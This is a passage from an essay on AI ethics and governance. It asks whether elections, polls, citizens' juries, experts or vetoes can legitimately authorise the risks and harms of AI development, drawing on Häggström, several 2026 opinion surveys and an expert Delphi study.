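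Officials get their authority from the public, but in the Pew survey, 67% of the American public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. This low confidence makes it harder to tell the tenant that officials have accepted the risk on her behalf, although it doesn't make a regulator's decision invalid.

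### Elections and collective consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but would carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström complains that Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he believes Altman is putting at risk.

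He calls for "democratically legitimate collective consent" rather than asking each of them individually, because a single refusal would then stop the project. Collective consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. He is mainly concerned with extinction, but applies the same demand to the upheaval he expects in the labour market even if all goes well.

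He wrote in August 2025 that none of this existed. A year later, data centres had become a prominent issue in major American races, so the first condition was partly met. But a vote for a candidate is also a vote on taxes, abortion and her other positions. Elections also leave out children, who use companion chatbots, and foreigners, who live with the results of American development. A majority can also outvote the same small group every time.

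Häggström also points out that accepted risks accumulate, whatever form the acceptance takes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. If voters accepted a 2% risk for each new model, and the risks were independent, the chance of extinction would pass 50% by the 35th release. Smaller harms also add up, so a public that accepts 20 injuries a year from one chatbot has not thereby accepted 200 a year from ten.

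### What the polls show

Nobody has held a national vote on whether AI's benefits are worth its harms, but pollsters have often asked. The results depend on the answer choices. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered American voters in February and March 2026 found that 34% thought the benefits outweighed the costs and 57% thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). Verasight asked 1,000 people in May whether they agreed that "on balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks", and offered a neutral answer. It found that 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither (*No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks*, 2026).

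About the same share of people supported AI in both polls, so the neutral answer seems to have attracted mostly people who would otherwise have been critical. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the samples and wording also differed. Gallup (2026) found even more people in the middle, with 52% saying AI did equal amounts of harm and good. Another 39% said it did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

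Opinion also varies by subject. In the Annenberg surveys, 57% of Americans expected AI to help medical research over the next ten years and 16% expected it to hurt. For jobs, 12% expected a positive effect and 58% a negative one. The figures were 12% and 51% for the accuracy of online news, and 6% and 69% for privacy.

Americans are more united about speed. In the Pew survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, while the rest were mostly unsure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports similar results from an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC: 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll in which a smaller share of voters, half, said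 AI was moving too fast.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Public opinion is less hostile in other countries. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* summarises a Mandate poll of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. In the poll, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in the seven continental European countries. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, more than 40% were neutral or didn't know. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries Ipsos polled.

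### What a poll can authorise

These polls can disprove a developer's claim that the public has accepted its work. A government can also use them to decide what to deal with first. In the October poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers. Roughly as many said the same about keeping AI under human control, but only about half did about promoting innovation.

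But other people's approval in a poll can't waive a tenant's complaint. Even if 90% of Americans approved of the boiler chatbot, most of them would face no risk from it. Poll results can't authorise a halt either. Respondents who answer "too fast" haven't specified how much slower development should be or which benefits they would give up, and neither the Pew question nor the AP-NORC question was about whether companies should have to justify present harms before training new models.

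Answers can also change quickly. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Most of the same people took part both times, so many had changed their minds. They may have had good reasons, but a government that treated each poll as a decision would have to keep reversing itself.

### A jury that said no

Citizens' assemblies give a small, randomly chosen group time to study a question. In 2024 the Belgian government had 60 people spend three weekends discussing AI in the European Union. Their report was advisory, so no company had to act on it.

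An assembly on nuclear waste storage had more effect. In 2016 the government of South Australia asked a jury of about 350 residents whether the state should store other countries' high-level waste for money. A royal commission had recommended pursuing the idea and forecast large profits. After questioning witnesses, two-thirds of the jurors concluded that the state should not do it under any circumstances. Many distrusted the forecasts and the government, and objected that Aboriginal people had not consented.

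The jury had no legal power to stop the plan. The premier, Jay Weatherill, responded by proposing a referendum, with a veto for the Aboriginal community whose land the site would use. The opposition party withdrew its support for the plan, and Weatherill abandoned it in 2017.

The jurors were much better informed than poll respondents, as Häggström wants voters to be. But nobody had elected them, and people who give up several days to discuss nuclear waste may care about it more than their neighbours do. A jury like this is best suited to examining a developer's reasons in public. An elected government would then make the decision and explain any disagreement with the jury.

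The case also shows that the process can end in a refusal, and a developer that asks the public to accept its justification has to be prepared for that.

### Can experts accept it for everyone?

One reason to leave the decision to experts is that most people can't check a developer's technical claims. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025.

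If organisations and governments took no further measures, the experts expected the most severe harm from these five:

- AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design;
- competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems;
- weapons and cyberattacks;
- the concentration of power;
- false or misleading information.

The order means little because their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks remained above 10%, including inequality and unemployment.

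The experts thought that users and affected members of the public were the most vulnerable to nearly all these risks. They thought that responsibility for dealing with these risks lay mainly with the developers of general-purpose models and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

The probabilities may be too high. Experts volunteered for the study and rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who study a danger tend to worry about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe or North America.

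Even perfect forecasts would not settle whether a harm was justified. The study did not cover what benefits would make a risk worth taking. Saeri and colleagues also note that disagreement about who is vulnerable is largely factual, so better evidence could resolve it, while disagreement about who is responsible is largely about values. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 2% risk of death, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to accept that risk for him. Experts can likewise reject a justification because its facts are wrong, but if the facts are right, someone else still has to decide whether they justify the harm.

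### Would a veto stop everything?

One objection to giving affected people authority is that somebody will always say no. If each of the 20 million tenants had a veto and only one in a million used it, there would still be 20 refusals. Some might refuse just to be paid for changing their minds. Häggström cites Hansson's view that a veto for everyone would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. Without a veto, though, Hansson thinks we should not speak of informed consent, because people can't opt out.

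Giving groups a veto would be little better. Translators could have blocked translation software, and handloom weavers could have blocked the power loom, however much everyone else stood to gain. Somebody would also have to decide which groups got a veto.

People can have a right to be heard and compensated without having a veto. When a government wants to build a railway through a house, the owner can usually object, challenge the decision in court and receive the value of the house, but she can't stop the railway just by refusing to sell. In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors asked that the people most affected by AI should have a say, which is closer to these rights than to a veto.

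The reply is good, but a hearing has little effect if the decision has already been made. The official who holds the hearing must be able to refuse permission and should have to answer the main objections in writing. Compensation also reaches only people who can be identified.

Some people should have a veto because their refusal burdens others very little. An image generator can block requests to undress a woman who has not consented and still draw whatever else its users want. A game studio can do without a digital copy of one actor's voice. Actual consent is a reasonable requirement in such cases, but it is much harder to require for a police facial recognition camera, which has to scan a woman's face before it can identify her as someone who refused.
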